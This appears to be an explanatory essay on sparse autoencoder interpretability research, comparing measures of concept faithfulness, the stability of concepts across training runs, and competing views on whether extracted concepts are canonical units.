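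| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | Kumar and Ahuja's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importance scores | 9% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random scores and concepts | 98% | 3% | 1% |

ConceptSHAP's measure scored random concepts far higher than the perfect ones. It trains a small neural network to turn codes back into activations, so the score depends on that network as well as on the concepts. ICE's measure detected random concepts but gave random importances a perfect score, because it never uses the importances. It therefore cannot support any claim that one concept matters more than another.

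Kumar and Ahuja propose multiplying each code by its importance score, adding up the results and comparing the total with the network's output for every class. With random importance scores, the totals still picked the right class 97.5% of the time, but the error in the predicted probabilities rose from 0 to 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. None of the seven extraction methods they tested was faithful by this standard, although the SAE came closest on the object-recognition task.

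Their check does little to help choose between runs, since two trained dictionaries will both be far better than random ones. Both runs in the earlier three-image example would get a perfect score on the new measure, although the second concept does something different in each. The measure also applies only to a network's final layer.

We can decide between rival runs by finding a case where they make different predictions. Deleting a concept does not help in that example, because the network responds to each run's edit exactly as that run predicts. New inputs are more useful, as the two extra images showed.

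### Four views of what extracted concepts are

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's concepts as a useful way to divide up activation space, and don't assume that the model has a single true set. They compare finding concepts to forming categories, which people can divide further in many ways. The best argument for this view is that many uses of a concept don't require it to be the only correct one. A concept that reliably detects harmful requests remains useful even if the next run divides those requests differently. Méloux and colleagues draw a parallel with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but give identical predictions.

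Anyone who takes this view still has to show that the concepts are more useful than those from frozen SAEs. If random directions detect sentiment as well as the trained dictionary does, then detecting sentiment doesn't justify training the dictionary. A concept's usefulness also isn't evidence that the model itself uses it, and Paulo and Belrose do not claim that it is.

Song and colleagues want researchers to treat consistency across runs as a requirement. Naming thousands of concepts takes a lot of work, and researchers have to repeat it if the next run returns different ones. Consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data is private, because outsiders can't inspect the examples behind a concept and need other evidence that it was not an accident of one run. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is good enough for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety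 need measurements showing that the concepts are stable. They argue that consistency would still matter if researchers studied larger circuits instead, because a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change from run to run.

Rare concepts are the least likely to meet this requirement. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, the most common concepts had an average matched cosine similarity of 0.96 between runs. For the rarest, active at most 2.4 times per million words or word pieces, the average was 0.51. A researcher who discards every unstable concept may therefore lose the one for an unusual but dangerous behaviour. Song and colleagues recognise that rare concepts can be critical and list their stability as an open problem. Until someone solves it, it seems better to keep unstable concepts and limit the claims made about them.

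Peng and colleagues argue that language models build their activations from a fixed set of atomic concepts. On this view, runs differ because their dictionaries are too small or have the wrong sparsity, so larger dictionaries should recover more of the set. Their uniqueness theorem shows that such a set would be hard to replace with another equally economical one. They also found that larger SAEs had about as many broad concepts as smaller ones, plus many more narrow ones, but k-means clusters only became narrower as their number increased. We would expect the SAE result if "music" were a concept in its own right, and not just a grouping of "jazz" and "opera" that disappears once the dictionary has room for both.

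Paulo and Belrose interpreted the effect of scale differently, because larger SAEs shared a smaller percentage of their concepts. But the number of shared concepts can rise while the percentage falls. Two SAEs shared about 14,000 concepts on Pythia 160M and about 39,000 on Llama 3 8B. This comparison shows that both findings can be true, but not that scale caused the increase, because the two models differ in other ways too.

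Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Stitching showed that small dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the concepts in larger dictionaries can be divided, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 concept vectors of the first. It split the concept for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a concept's parts, a language model picked the right concept out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the concept vectors, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" may lie outside them.

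Leask and colleagues explain such compounds by the pressure for sparsity. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can store these six concepts and use two per object. A larger one can store all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one per object, which the training objective rewards. Enlarging the dictionary would then move it further from the basic concepts. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

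Leask and colleagues treat concepts from smaller dictionaries as the parts, and describe concepts from a large dictionary as combinations of them. Peng and colleagues disagree, and describe the "transform" concept in a small dictionary as a mixture of several from a large one. The colour example suggests a way to test individual cases. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a "blue square" concept at (1, 1) fits perfectly as long as the two always appear in equal amounts. An object with activations (2, 1) distinguishes the two descriptions, because the combined concept leaves a tenth of the squared length unexplained, while the separate concepts explain all of it.

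For "Einstein", the equivalent would be some texts that emphasise his physics and others that emphasise his fame. If the activations shift towards "scientist" in the first group and "famous person" in the second, these separate parts describe the activations better than a single "Einstein" concept. If the proportions of the two parts never change, both descriptions fit, and another run may return either.
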